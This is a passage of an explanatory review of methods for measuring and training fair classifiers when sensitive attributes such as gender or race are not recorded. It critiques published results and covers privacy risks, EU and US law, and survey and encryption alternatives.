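The results were better on celebrity photographs from CelebA, where Zhu, Yao and colleagues added random noise to an accurate gender classifier and simulated the other two proxies. When the proxies were only 58% accurate, the uncorrected estimate of the parity gap was off by 78%, and the two corrected estimates were off by 9% and 20%. But this noise satisfied the independence condition by design.

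They also used the corrected gap to train fairer classifiers on CelebA. The parity gap was 0.058 after training with the uncorrected proxy and 0.021 after training with true gender. With the correction, it ranged from 0.015 to 0.045, depending on which network processed the photographs, and every corrected classifier was more accurate than the uncorrected one. This experiment provides some evidence that the method helps to train a fair classifier, although Jiang and colleagues criticise the work for not showing this.

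A lender might try to build three proxies by training separate autoencoders on its table of features, payment links and messages. Their errors would probably be less alike than those of three classifiers that all use names. But the equations recover whatever hidden division makes the proxies agree. If all three autoencoders mainly picked up which town an applicant lives in, the lender would accurately measure the gap between towns instead of the gap between the sensitive groups.

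## How inference compares with methods that do without it

A lender that hasn't recorded its applicants' gender could, without inferring it, train its classifier to do better for the applicants it serves worst, or to treat applicants equally across groups defined in some other way. These methods avoid the errors of an inferred attribute, but most of them don't let the lender choose fairness by gender rather than by, say, town.

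### Reweighting people the classifier serves badly

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, aim for max-min fairness, which means serving the worst-served group as well as possible:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\min_s U_s(h).$$

Here $U_s(h)$ is the performance of classifier h in group s, measured by AUC. The definition permits gaps between groups. Suppose one classifier is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and another is right for 78% of both. The first is better under max-min fairness, because even its lower accuracy, 80% for women, is above 78%.

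Without S, nobody can compute the minimum over groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) instead uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The user sets a minimum group size, such as 10% of applicants, and DRO reduces the error for the worst-served set of at least that many people, whatever groups they belong to. With 1,000 applicants, it concentrates on roughly the 100 with the largest errors. If the records give the wrong repayment label for 50 of them, half of the cases DRO concentrates on train the model to fit incorrect labels.

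Lahoti and colleagues' method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), tries to avoid such outliers. A second network, the adversary, reads each person's features and label and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The person's weight in training is

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

If the adversary outputs 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for four people, their weights are 2.6, 2.6, 1.4 and 1.4. The adversary is trained to raise the weighted error and the classifier to lower it. A linear adversary worked best in the experiments. It can raise the weights of people a simple rule picks out, such as applicants with low incomes who repaid, but not of people scattered at random. ARL improved the AUC of the worst-served groups on the Adult, COMPAS and law school admissions datasets, though Lahoti and colleagues found that noisy labels still harmed it.

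Neither method pursues demographic parity. A perfect classifier is ideal by the max-min standard, even if its approval rates differ widely between groups. When Zhu and colleagues compared ARL with FairWS on Adult, ARL had the highest accuracy of any method (0.861), but its parity gap was larger than a plain classifier's (0.141 compared with 0.089).

### Clusters and named features

KSMOTE uses clusters of similar people as its groups. Zhao, Dai and colleagues object that a company worried about gender might get clusters that reflect race instead.

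KSMOTE did badly in Zhu and colleagues' tests. On Adult, its parity gap was only 0.012, but its accuracy was 0.560. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would give an accuracy of about 0.75 and a parity gap of zero. On the credit graph, KSMOTE's parity gap was 0.258, more than twice the plain classifier's.

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) separately tests a related technique, KMeans-SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer label. KMeans-SMOTE and other common ways of balancing the labels increased the bias of a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, because they made the groups less balanced. The paper proposes Fair-SMOTE, which balances groups and labels together and therefore requires the sensitive attribute to be recorded.

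Among these methods, only FairRF can target a chosen attribute, such as gender or race. The user names features related to that attribute, and the classifier learns to make predictions uncorrelated with each of them, using weights that it adjusts during training. The protection depends on which features the user names, and it weakens if the predictions remain correlated with them after training. On Adult, for example, if the predictions keep a correlation of 0.1 with position in the household, the upper limit on their correlation with gender, given by Zhao, Dai and colleagues' theorem, rises from 0.81 to 0.87.

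FairRF and the autoencoders therefore depend on the same kind of expert knowledge. The autoencoders have the advantage of being able to combine features and use links or text that have no obvious column for FairRF to penalise.

### Searching for the most unequal split

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Fits All*, wanted a graph classifier that would be fair for many attributes after a single round of training. Their method, FairINV, looks for the division of people that an ordinary classifier treats most unequally:

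1. An ordinary graph neural network learns to predict the label.
2. One network scores the links, and another uses the scores to give each person a probability of belonging to each of two groups.
3. Both networks train to make the ordinary classifier's fit as poor as possible within the groups. The measure of fit is how quickly a group's loss would change if all of the classifier's outputs were scaled up or down.
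4. After three such searches, a new classifier minimises the variance of the loss across the groups plus α times the mean loss.

The variance term is weak at the published settings. If two groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With α = 10, which FairINV used on three of its five datasets, removing the difference reduces the training objective by as much as lowering the mean loss by 0.001. The new classifier also uses the link scores, so part of FairINV's effect may come from them.

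Zhu, Li and colleagues tested one trained model against several attributes. The table gives a selection of their demographic parity gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset | Attribute | Plain GCN | FairINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gender | 36.3 ± 4.6 | 0.8 ± 1.2 |
| German | Age | 20.2 ± 5.2 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| Bail | Race | 9.2 ± 0.6 | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
| Bail | Gender | 11.5 ± 0.2 | 12.1 ± 5.6 |
| Pokec-z | Region | 3.9 ± 0.4 | 2.7 ± 1.0 |
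| Pokec-z | Age | 33.1 ± 0.6 | 27.5 ± 3.3 |
| Pokec-n | Region | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| Pokec-n | Age | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |

On Pokec-n, FairINV reduced a small gap between regions but did not reduce a 40-point gap between age groups. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the crude division of users at the median age. Whatever the cause, FairINV would not have helped a company concerned about age, and the company could not have discovered this without recorded ages.

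FairINV's striking results on the German data probably come from approving almost everyone, which shrinks the gap between groups for any attribute. In the original data, 700 of the 1,000 bank clients are good risks, so a classifier that called everyone a good risk would have an F1 score of 1,400/1,700, or 82.4%, which is exactly FairINV's score. FairINV's AUC of 69% means that its scores still rank people to some extent, but they can do so even if nearly all of them are above the approval threshold.

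### Using gradients

*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also does not infer demographic groups. It builds on the observation that when a graph network misclassifies people, the gradients of its loss sometimes differ between these groups. A gradient here measures how much the network's loss on a person would change if that person's features changed slightly.

Grad2Fair first trains a network only on the half of the people it is most confident about, which exaggerates any shortcuts the network has learned. It then finds the people this network misclassifies, computes the size of each person's gradient, and rescales these sizes so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. It trains a final network on everyone, giving each misclassified person a weight of 1 plus λ times their rescaled gradient size and everyone else a weight of 1. For example, if three misclassified people have gradient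 sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the rescaled sizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and with λ = 10 the weights are 1, 6 and 11.

This procedure gives more weight to people who break the usual pattern, and the proof of its benefit treats them as if they were a demographic group. If a lender usually approves men and rejects women, these people are the women it approved and the men it rejected, so they include both genders. Giving them more weight could still weaken the link between gender and approval. But the procedure would also give more weight to people who break any other pattern, and the lender cannot choose which pattern it affects.

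The signal is also weak on some data. On Pokec-z, the gradients of the two regions overlapped completely. Exaggerating the shortcuts increased the difference between their average gradients by only 18% with a GCN, but thirteenfold with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' vectors.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues compared Grad2Fair with three other methods. FairGKD trains a classifier to imitate models that saw only the features or only the links. Fairwos has an encoder that produces substitute attributes. FDKD imitates an overfitted model. These are some of the parity gaps in percentage points:

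| Dataset and network | Plain | FairGKD | Fairwos | FDKD | Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 11.9 ± 0.4 | 11.8 ± 0.1 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 11.6 ± 0.1 | 4.7 ± 4.6 |
| Credit, GIN | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 10.6 ± 1.9 | 11.0 ± 2.4 | 12.1 ± 1.2 | 4.9 ± 3.3 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 2.8 ± 0.8 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 3.6 ± 1.0 | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 4.4 | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 1.6 ± 1.2 |

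Grad2Fair has the smallest gap in every row, but its gap on Credit varied enormously between runs. Some of the improvement on Credit may come from approving more customers. About 22% of the customers in the original data defaulted. Combined with the reported accuracy and F1 scores, this implies that the share of customers approved rose from roughly 69% with the plain GCN to 80% with Grad2Fair. Approving everyone would have been about 78% accurate with no gap, while all of the methods had an accuracy of 72% to 75% on Credit.

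None of the three competitors is a VAE. Zhu, Xie and colleagues write that VAE-based methods are prone to passing on their errors, and they discuss fairGNN-WOD but did not run it. Fairwos is the closest substitute because it also infers a stand-in for the attribute. Fairwos increased the gap on Pokec-z with a GIN, which slightly supports their criticism.

### Baselines that changed between versions

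The most direct comparison of autoencoders with these other methods is the one by Zhu and colleagues, which includes FairWS, SRCVAE, ARL, KSMOTE and FairRF. The table collects the baseline results that changed most between the preprint and the journal article, with FairWS for comparison:

| Dataset | Method | Preprint accuracy | Preprint parity gap | Journal accuracy | Journal parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
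| Credit Defaulter | FairRF | 0.561 | 0.008 | 0.682 | 0.106 |
| Credit Defaulter | Links deleted | 0.576 | 0.041 | 0.674 | 0.092 |
| Credit Defaulter | FairWS | 0.720 | 0.087 | 0.720 | 0.087 |
| Animate | FairRF | 0.555 | 0.010 | 0.715 | 0.291 |
| Animate | Reviews deleted | 0.699 | 0.197 | 0.715 | 0.273 |
| Animate | ARL | 0.688 | 0.132 | 0.688 | 0.332 |
| Animate | FairWS | 0.726 | 0.247 | 0.726 | 0.247 |

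Between the two versions, every baseline parity gap that changed became larger, while accuracy rose or stayed the same. The baselines' results on Adult did not change. FairWS's accuracy and fairness figures, including the standard deviations, are identical in both versions, even though the number of runs differs. Its scores for recovering the sensitive attribute changed slightly, for example from 0.762 to 0.748 on Adult.

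The journal article doesn't explain the new figures, but it adds that all baselines use the same underlying network "for fair comparison". A change of network could account for the new figures in the FairRF and deletion rows. The ARL row differs in only one digit, so that change may correct a misprint.

The change reverses the ranking on fairness. In the preprint, FairRF had much smaller parity gaps than FairWS on the graph and the text, but it lost a lot of accuracy. In the journal version, FairWS has both smaller parity gaps and higher accuracy.

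FairRF's preprint result on the credit graph is unimpressive. The task is to predict who is married, and guessing "not married" every time would be right for about 54% of people. Using the plain classifier for 8% of people and this constant guess for everyone else would give a parity gap of 0.008 and an accuracy of about 0.555, almost the same as FairRF. In the journal version, FairRF is less accurate and less fair than the plain classifier, so at least one of the two versions probably used poor settings for it.

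### Choosing settings without the attribute

Every method here has settings that strongly affect the result, as SRCVAE's sensitivity to λ showed. A researcher who has the true sensitive attribute can try many values and keep the one that gives the fairest model, but a lender without that attribute can measure only accuracy. Choosing by accuracy alone will usually favour the weakest fairness penalty.

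Of these papers, Lahoti and colleagues deal with this most clearly, since they used the protected attributes only to compute each group's final AUC, not for training or validation.

Zhu and colleagues tuned their baselines on validation data but don't state whether they selected for accuracy, fairness or a combination. The journal article lists five values of λ that they tried for FairWS, from 0.01 to 0.05. The settings in the preprint include 0.017 and 0.00042, which are not on that list, so the actual search must have been different or finer. A value like 0.00042 would be hard to arrive at without looking at a fairness measure.

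Zhu, Li and colleagues give different settings for each dataset without explaining the choice. In the comparisons, they also added the sensitive attribute to FairINV's input features because the competing methods used it. This makes them more even, but a company without the attribute could not run that version.

Grad2Fair's problem definition rules out demographic information in training, validation and testing. On Credit and Pokec-n, however, Zhu, Xie and colleagues left out the stage that exaggerates shortcuts. They explain that leaving it out improved both fairness and accuracy on Credit, but they needed the true attribute to know that fairness had improved.

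The researchers also searched far more settings for their own method. The ranges they list give 1,040 combinations for Grad2Fair and 50 for each competitor. If all settings were equally good and the measured gaps varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 1,040 would look about a point better than the best of 50. This would inflate the reported results only if the researchers chose settings by the same fairness figures they report, and they don't say how they chose.

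Zhu, Xie and colleagues propose GradDist, a fairness measure that doesn't need the sensitive attribute. It plots the gradients of misclassified people and divides the distance between the two highest peaks by the full range. On three families of artificial datasets, each with seven levels of bias, its correlation with the level of bias was at least 0.87.

These results are promising, but the tests varied only one built-in bias. In a lender's data, the two peaks could correspond to any two kinds of applicant. On Pokec-z, where the regions' gradients overlap, GradDist could not detect a gap between regions. A modest sample of recorded values of the sensitive attribute would be more reliable.

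### Beating a classifier that has the attribute

FairWS beat a method that uses the true attribute, and FairINV beat several such methods on graphs. On Pokec-n, FairINV's gap between regions was 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 for FairGNN.

Access to the sensitive attribute can't make the best achievable result worse, because a developer who has the attribute can ignore it and run FairWS. The true upper bound is therefore the best result of any method that may use the attribute, not the result of one penalty with one weight. When a method without the attribute beats one that uses it, the likely explanations are that the method that used it had a weaker penalty, less tuning, or a penalty designed for a different measure. The penalty in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, for example, targets demographic parity, so it doesn't guarantee a small equal opportunity gap, the measure on which FairWS's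 lead was largest.

Zhu, Li and colleagues encountered the third problem in their own method, FairINV. Its performance apparently still suffered when they replaced the inferred groups with the true ones. FairINV equalises the loss between groups, but groups with equal losses can have very different approval rates, so using the true groups need not produce a smaller parity gap.

When Grari and colleagues compared accuracy at equal fairness, the method with the true attribute won, as it should.

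### The same few datasets

Researchers often use Adult, COMPAS, the credit card data and the two Pokec networks, but baseline results differ between papers. On Pokec-n, a plain graph network has a gap between regions of 2.8 points in both *Grad2Fair* and *One Fits All*, 8.4 in *fairGNN-WOD*, and 11.1 in Lina and Silva's experiments. The autoencoder in *fairGNN-WOD* reduced the gap from 8.4 to 2.8 points, the same as the plain network's gap in *Grad2Fair* and *One Fits All*.

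When competitors rerun a method as a baseline, they roughly replicate it, but the results are hard to interpret when the starting gaps differ. FairGNN ended with a gap of about two points on Pokec-n in both *One Fits All* and Lina and Silva's experiments, but this was a reduction of a fifth in one case and four fifths in the other.

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of fairness method. In Zhu, Xie and colleagues' experiments on Pokec-n, a plain GIN had a fairness gap of 0.8 points and an accuracy of 67.9%, while a GCN with the fairness method Grad2Fair had a gap of 0.9 points and an accuracy of 67.2%. Switching from a GCN to a plain GIN could therefore have achieved about the same fairness as adding Grad2Fair.

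The data are also old and somewhat artificial. The Pokec profiles date from 2012 and the Bail records from 1990 to 2009. The links in Bail and Credit join people with similar records. The comparisons above all use fixed datasets, so they don't test what happens when a lender uses the classifier and its applicants change. To test this, the lender would have to collect gender from at least a sample of its applicants.

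## Privacy, law and the classification of people

A lender that leaves gender off its application form gives applicants some protection, because nobody can misuse or steal data that was never collected. Inferring gender partly undoes this protection. If the field is optional, the model estimates gender even for applicants who chose to leave it blank, and most of them will never know about the estimate or be able to correct it.

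The encoder only combines clues from the links, writing and other features in the lender's records, so its estimate adds no new information about gender. But storing the estimates in a column lets anyone with access to the database sort people by inferred gender in seconds, without the work of interpreting a year of payments and messages.

### Labels, probabilities and unnamed vectors

How much a stored estimate reveals about a person depends partly on whether it is a label or a probability. Suppose half of the applicants are women and the labels are right for 75% of each group. The odds that an applicant labelled as a woman is one are then 3 to 1, up from even. A probability can reveal more than a label about applicants who are easy to classify, and less about those who are hard to classify. A probability of 0.98 that an applicant is a woman means odds of 49 to 1, while a probability of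 0.55 means odds of only about 1.2 to 1.

The entries of a latent vector have no names, but that offers little protection. Suppose the vectors form two equal clusters, one 75% women and the other 75% men, and a thief who has copied them knows the gender of 11 randomly chosen people in one cluster. The majority gender among those 11 matches the cluster's majority about 97% of the time. When it does, the thief can guess everybody's gender with 75% accuracy, just as if the lender had stored labels.

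A vector can also hold far more information beyond the attribute the lender wanted than a yes-or-no label for gender can. SRCVAE worked best on the Adult dataset with five latent dimensions, and the small β in FairWS hardly limits what its sensitive vector stores. Either model's vector could encode ethnic origin or health along with gender, and someone who knew these attributes for a few hundred people could train a classifier to infer them from other people's vectors.

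SRCVAE and FairWS use the inferred attribute only in training, so the lender can delete it once the classifier is finished. The lender would have to delete the encoder too, because the encoder can recreate the inferred attribute from the original records.

### What the finished classifier reveals

The classifier's predictions can still reveal gender after the lender has deleted the estimates. In an attribute inference attack, someone who can see a model's predictions uses them to guess a sensitive attribute. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, tested such attacks for race and sex on four datasets. On US census data, they trained the target classifier on 24,752 people, trained the attacking network on 4,950 others whose attributes it was given, and tested the attack on a further 1,238.

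The attacks were scored by balanced accuracy, so always guessing "white" scores only 50%, even though 90% of the people in the census data are white.

For yes-or-no decisions, the best attack's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is one half plus half the demographic parity gap. In the auditor's table from the beginning, the lender approved 40% of women and 80% of men. An attacker who guesses "man" for everyone with a loan and "woman" for everyone else is right for 80% of the men and 60% of the women, or 70% on average. If fairness training reduced the gap to 5 percentage points, the best attack would average 52.5%. Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that group fairness protects the attribute without losing more accuracy than fairness training already gives up.

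That conclusion needs qualifying for a lender without recorded attributes, because Aalmoes and colleagues used fairness methods that train with the true attribute. If a lender equalises approval rates between inferred groups, the rates can still differ between the true groups. In the earlier example with a hidden 32-point gap, an attacker would score 66%. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee protection either, because a perfect predictor satisfies it even when approval rates differ by 40 points, and the attack then scores 70% again.

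Scores can also reveal more about people than decisions do. In the earlier example of a lender whose scores had zero covariance with gender, an attacker could still determine everyone's gender from the scores.

Fairness training may make other privacy leaks worse. *Dikaios* (2022) distinguishes attacks that infer one person's attribute from attacks that recover a statistic about the whole dataset, such as the share of women. Earlier studies that Aalmoes and colleagues cite found that group fairness makes models more vulnerable to attacks that recover such statistics and to attacks that reveal whether a particular person was in the training data.

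### European Union law

EU data protection law applies to inferring personal data as well as collecting it, but it protects some attributes much more strongly than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, with limited exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation among them. Gender and age are not on the list, so an EU lender that infers either one has to follow only the GDPR's ordinary rules, such as having a lawful basis for the processing.

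The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted the special categories broadly. Case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The declarations, much of which an ethics commission published online, named each declarant's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. The Court ruled that publishing data that can indirectly disclose sexual orientation counts as processing a special category.

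The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), holding that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy on Amazon were health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. The prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company is not trying to obtain it.

Neither case involved a statistical model, but the reasoning seems to apply to one. A lender could hardly defend inferring people's ethnic origin by arguing that the inference is wrong for 30% of them. It also wouldn't help much that the autoencoder was meant to infer gender if its latent vector also revealed ethnic origin. Some of the lender's raw records may already fall under Article 9, since payments to a church or a trade union support the same kind of deduction. It remains unclear how weak a statistical clue has to be before Article 9 stops applying.

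The EU's AI Act has an exception for work on bias, which legislators widened in July 2026. The original exception, Article 10(5), covered only providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's credit. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and companies that merely use AI. The regulation's preamble justifies this by describing bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for an exception.

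Article 4a allows processing only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
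- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

A lender that trained an autoencoder without recorded values would have trouble meeting the first and last conditions. To show that inferring ethnic origin was necessary for correcting bias, it would presumably need evidence that the latent variable represents ethnic origin, which its own records can't provide. A vector that contains information about health or religion as a by-product is even harder to justify as strictly necessary.

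Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026. It grants a permission, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. The AI Act does impose that duty on providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment also postponed their obligations for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In January 2026, EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the requirement that this kind of processing be strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary". However, the campaign group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the regulation weakens or complicates the safeguards for special category data.

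A separate proposal would amend the GDPR to add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a concerns the deliberate use of such data to counter bias (ztfr.eu, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), but the proposal is not yet law.

### United States law

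US credit law restricts asking for an attribute more than inferring it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for loans to buy or refinance the applicant's home, where lenders must ask so that regulators can check for discrimination. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record their race, ethnicity and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname.

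Supervisors usually have no record of applicants' race for car loans and personal loans, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method works like the race proxy in the North Carolina insurance data but doesn't use first names. If an applicant's surname gives odds of 1 to 1 that they are Black rather than white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 3 to 1.

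The legal reason for estimating unrecorded sensitive attributes has weakened since 2025. Such estimates mainly serve to detect disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove the concept from their rules and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. A year later the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability.

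The CFPB bases its argument on the text of ECOA. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that ECOA lacks the language about effects found in some other anti-discrimination statutes, and that the original effects test relied on legislative history alone. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It is uncertain whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

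The CFPB had already changed its practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Bureau told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which an estimate of race from surname and address does little to provide.

Disparate-impact law still applies to some lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act still covers many home loans and that state laws are unaffected. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, where lenders are also least likely to have recorded sensitive attributes.

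The legal focus on intent may make fairness training riskier. A lender that penalises its classifier for depending on inferred race has documented that it aims to change outcomes by race. The lender could respond that the finished classifier never receives race and applies one rule to everybody. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these points.

The table summarises the difference between collecting and inferring for an ordinary personal loan:

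| | Asking the applicant | Inferring from records |
|---|---|---|
| EU, ethnic origin | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| EU, gender | Ordinary GDPR rules | Ordinary GDPR rules |
| US, race or sex | Generally prohibited | No general ban in Regulation B, but the lender may not base decisions on it |

### Objections to assigning people a group

A lawful inference can still harm the person it describes. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, examine this problem for sexual orientation and gender identity. Their most serious concern is outing, the exposure of someone's orientation or identity without consent, which can lead to job loss, violence or, in some countries, prosecution. They point to models that identify LGBTQ+ patients from clinical notes to check the quality of their care. Although well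 intended, these models could out patients who had never told their doctors.

Their second objection is that some characteristics may not be measurable. Sexual orientation and gender identity can change over time and between social settings, and the definitions of racial groups have shifted. Many censuses had no category for multiracial people until fairly recently. If a characteristic has no fixed value, a more accurate model won't make it measurable.

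Proxies can also reinforce stereotypes. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess sexual orientation and reported high accuracy. Critics later attributed this accuracy largely to flaws in the study. Tomasev and colleagues object that such systems encourage the belief that appearance or behaviour is what makes someone gay. FairWS requires users to list the features "related" to gender, which can encourage a milder form of this stereotyping.

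A more practical defect of a model with only two groups is that it can miss a disparity affecting a third. Suppose a lender has 490 female, 490 male and 20 non-binary applicants, and approves half of the women, half of the men and none of the non-binary applicants. If a binary model splits the 20 evenly, each inferred group has 500 members and 245 approvals, so the measured gap is zero. fairGNN-WOD assumes two groups, so it could not represent the third separately. A continuous latent vector could in principle, but representing 20 people in 1,000 separately would do little to improve reconstruction.

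### The case for estimating anyway

The main reply is that discrimination can continue unnoticed if nobody can measure it. Tomasev and colleagues accept this, and warn that when health datasets omit sexual orientation or HIV status to protect patients, it can become impossible to check whether a model works for the people concerned. One system they describe, which predicts who will contract HIV, identified 46.4% of future cases among men in its validation data and none among women. The researchers could find this failure only because they knew the patients' gender.

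They still consider proxies a possible way to achieve fairness where the data provide enough context, alongside methods that need no group labels, such as adversarial reweighting.

The harm an estimate does also depends on its purpose. A wrong guess about one applicant has almost no effect on a fairness penalty averaged over thousands of people, and nobody has to see the guess. A wrong guess does much more harm if a bank employee reads it in the applicant's file or uses it to address a letter. Someone who discriminates also acts on a guess, so if a loan officer turned down people whose names sounded foreign, an estimate based on names might capture the discrimination better than the applicants' own descriptions of their ethnicity.

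These replies assume that the estimate measures roughly what it should. They are stronger for a surname-based method that researchers have checked against self-reported race than for a latent variable that might represent a town instead. They are weakest for sexual orientation, where a leak can be dangerous and few datasets exist to check the estimates.

### Surveys, third parties and encrypted audits

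A lender could instead ask people directly, in a voluntary survey that it keeps separate from its decisions. In the EU, explicit consent is one of the exceptions to Article 9. In the US, Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test of their compliance.

Surveys are limited mainly by sample size and uneven response. To measure a gap in approval rates to within three percentage points, when about half of applicants get a loan, a lender needs about 2,100 respondents in each of two equal groups. If 30% of people respond, the lender must invite roughly 14,000. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the same precision requires over 100,000 respondents. A larger survey also doesn't correct for people who don't respond because they expect unfair treatment. Tomasev and colleagues expect self-identification to reach only a fraction of queer people.

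Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, may persuade more people to answer. Each respondent secretly uses a random device to decide whether to answer truthfully, with probability 75%, or give the opposite answer. No single answer therefore proves anything about the person who gave it. With two groups of equal size, the measured gap between them is half the true gap, so the lender doubles it. This correction is valid because the errors are random by design, which nobody can assume about an autoencoder's errors. The survey needs four times as many respondents as direct questioning for the same precision.

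Applicants can tell their gender to a trusted third party instead of the lender. The lender sends the third party its decisions and receives the approval rates for women and men. Even these rates can reveal an individual's gender. If the lender submits the same list twice with one applicant's decision changed, and only the women's rate changes, that applicant is a woman. The third party therefore has to restrict repeated requests or add a little noise to its results.

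Encryption can remove the need to trust one body with everyone's answers. In secret sharing, each applicant encodes "woman" as 1 and "man" as 0, and splits this number into two random-looking shares whose sum has the right last digit. One goes to the lender and the other to an auditor:

| Approved applicant | Secret | Lender's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 7 |
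| Third | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Last digit of total | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The lender and the auditor each add up their own column and exchange only the last digit of the total. Since 8 + 4 = 12, the last digit is 2, so two of the three approved applicants are women. Neither side has learned which two, provided that they don't pool their shares. (A real system would use much larger numbers, so that the count can exceed nine.)

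Both designs can support training as well as auditing, because a covariance penalty also consists of sums over people. But they are hard to reconcile with Article 4a, which forbids a company that relies on it from transmitting special category data to other parties. An outside body that audits for ethnic bias would probably have to collect the data from applicants itself, with their explicit consent. It is also unclear whether one encrypted share counts as special category data.
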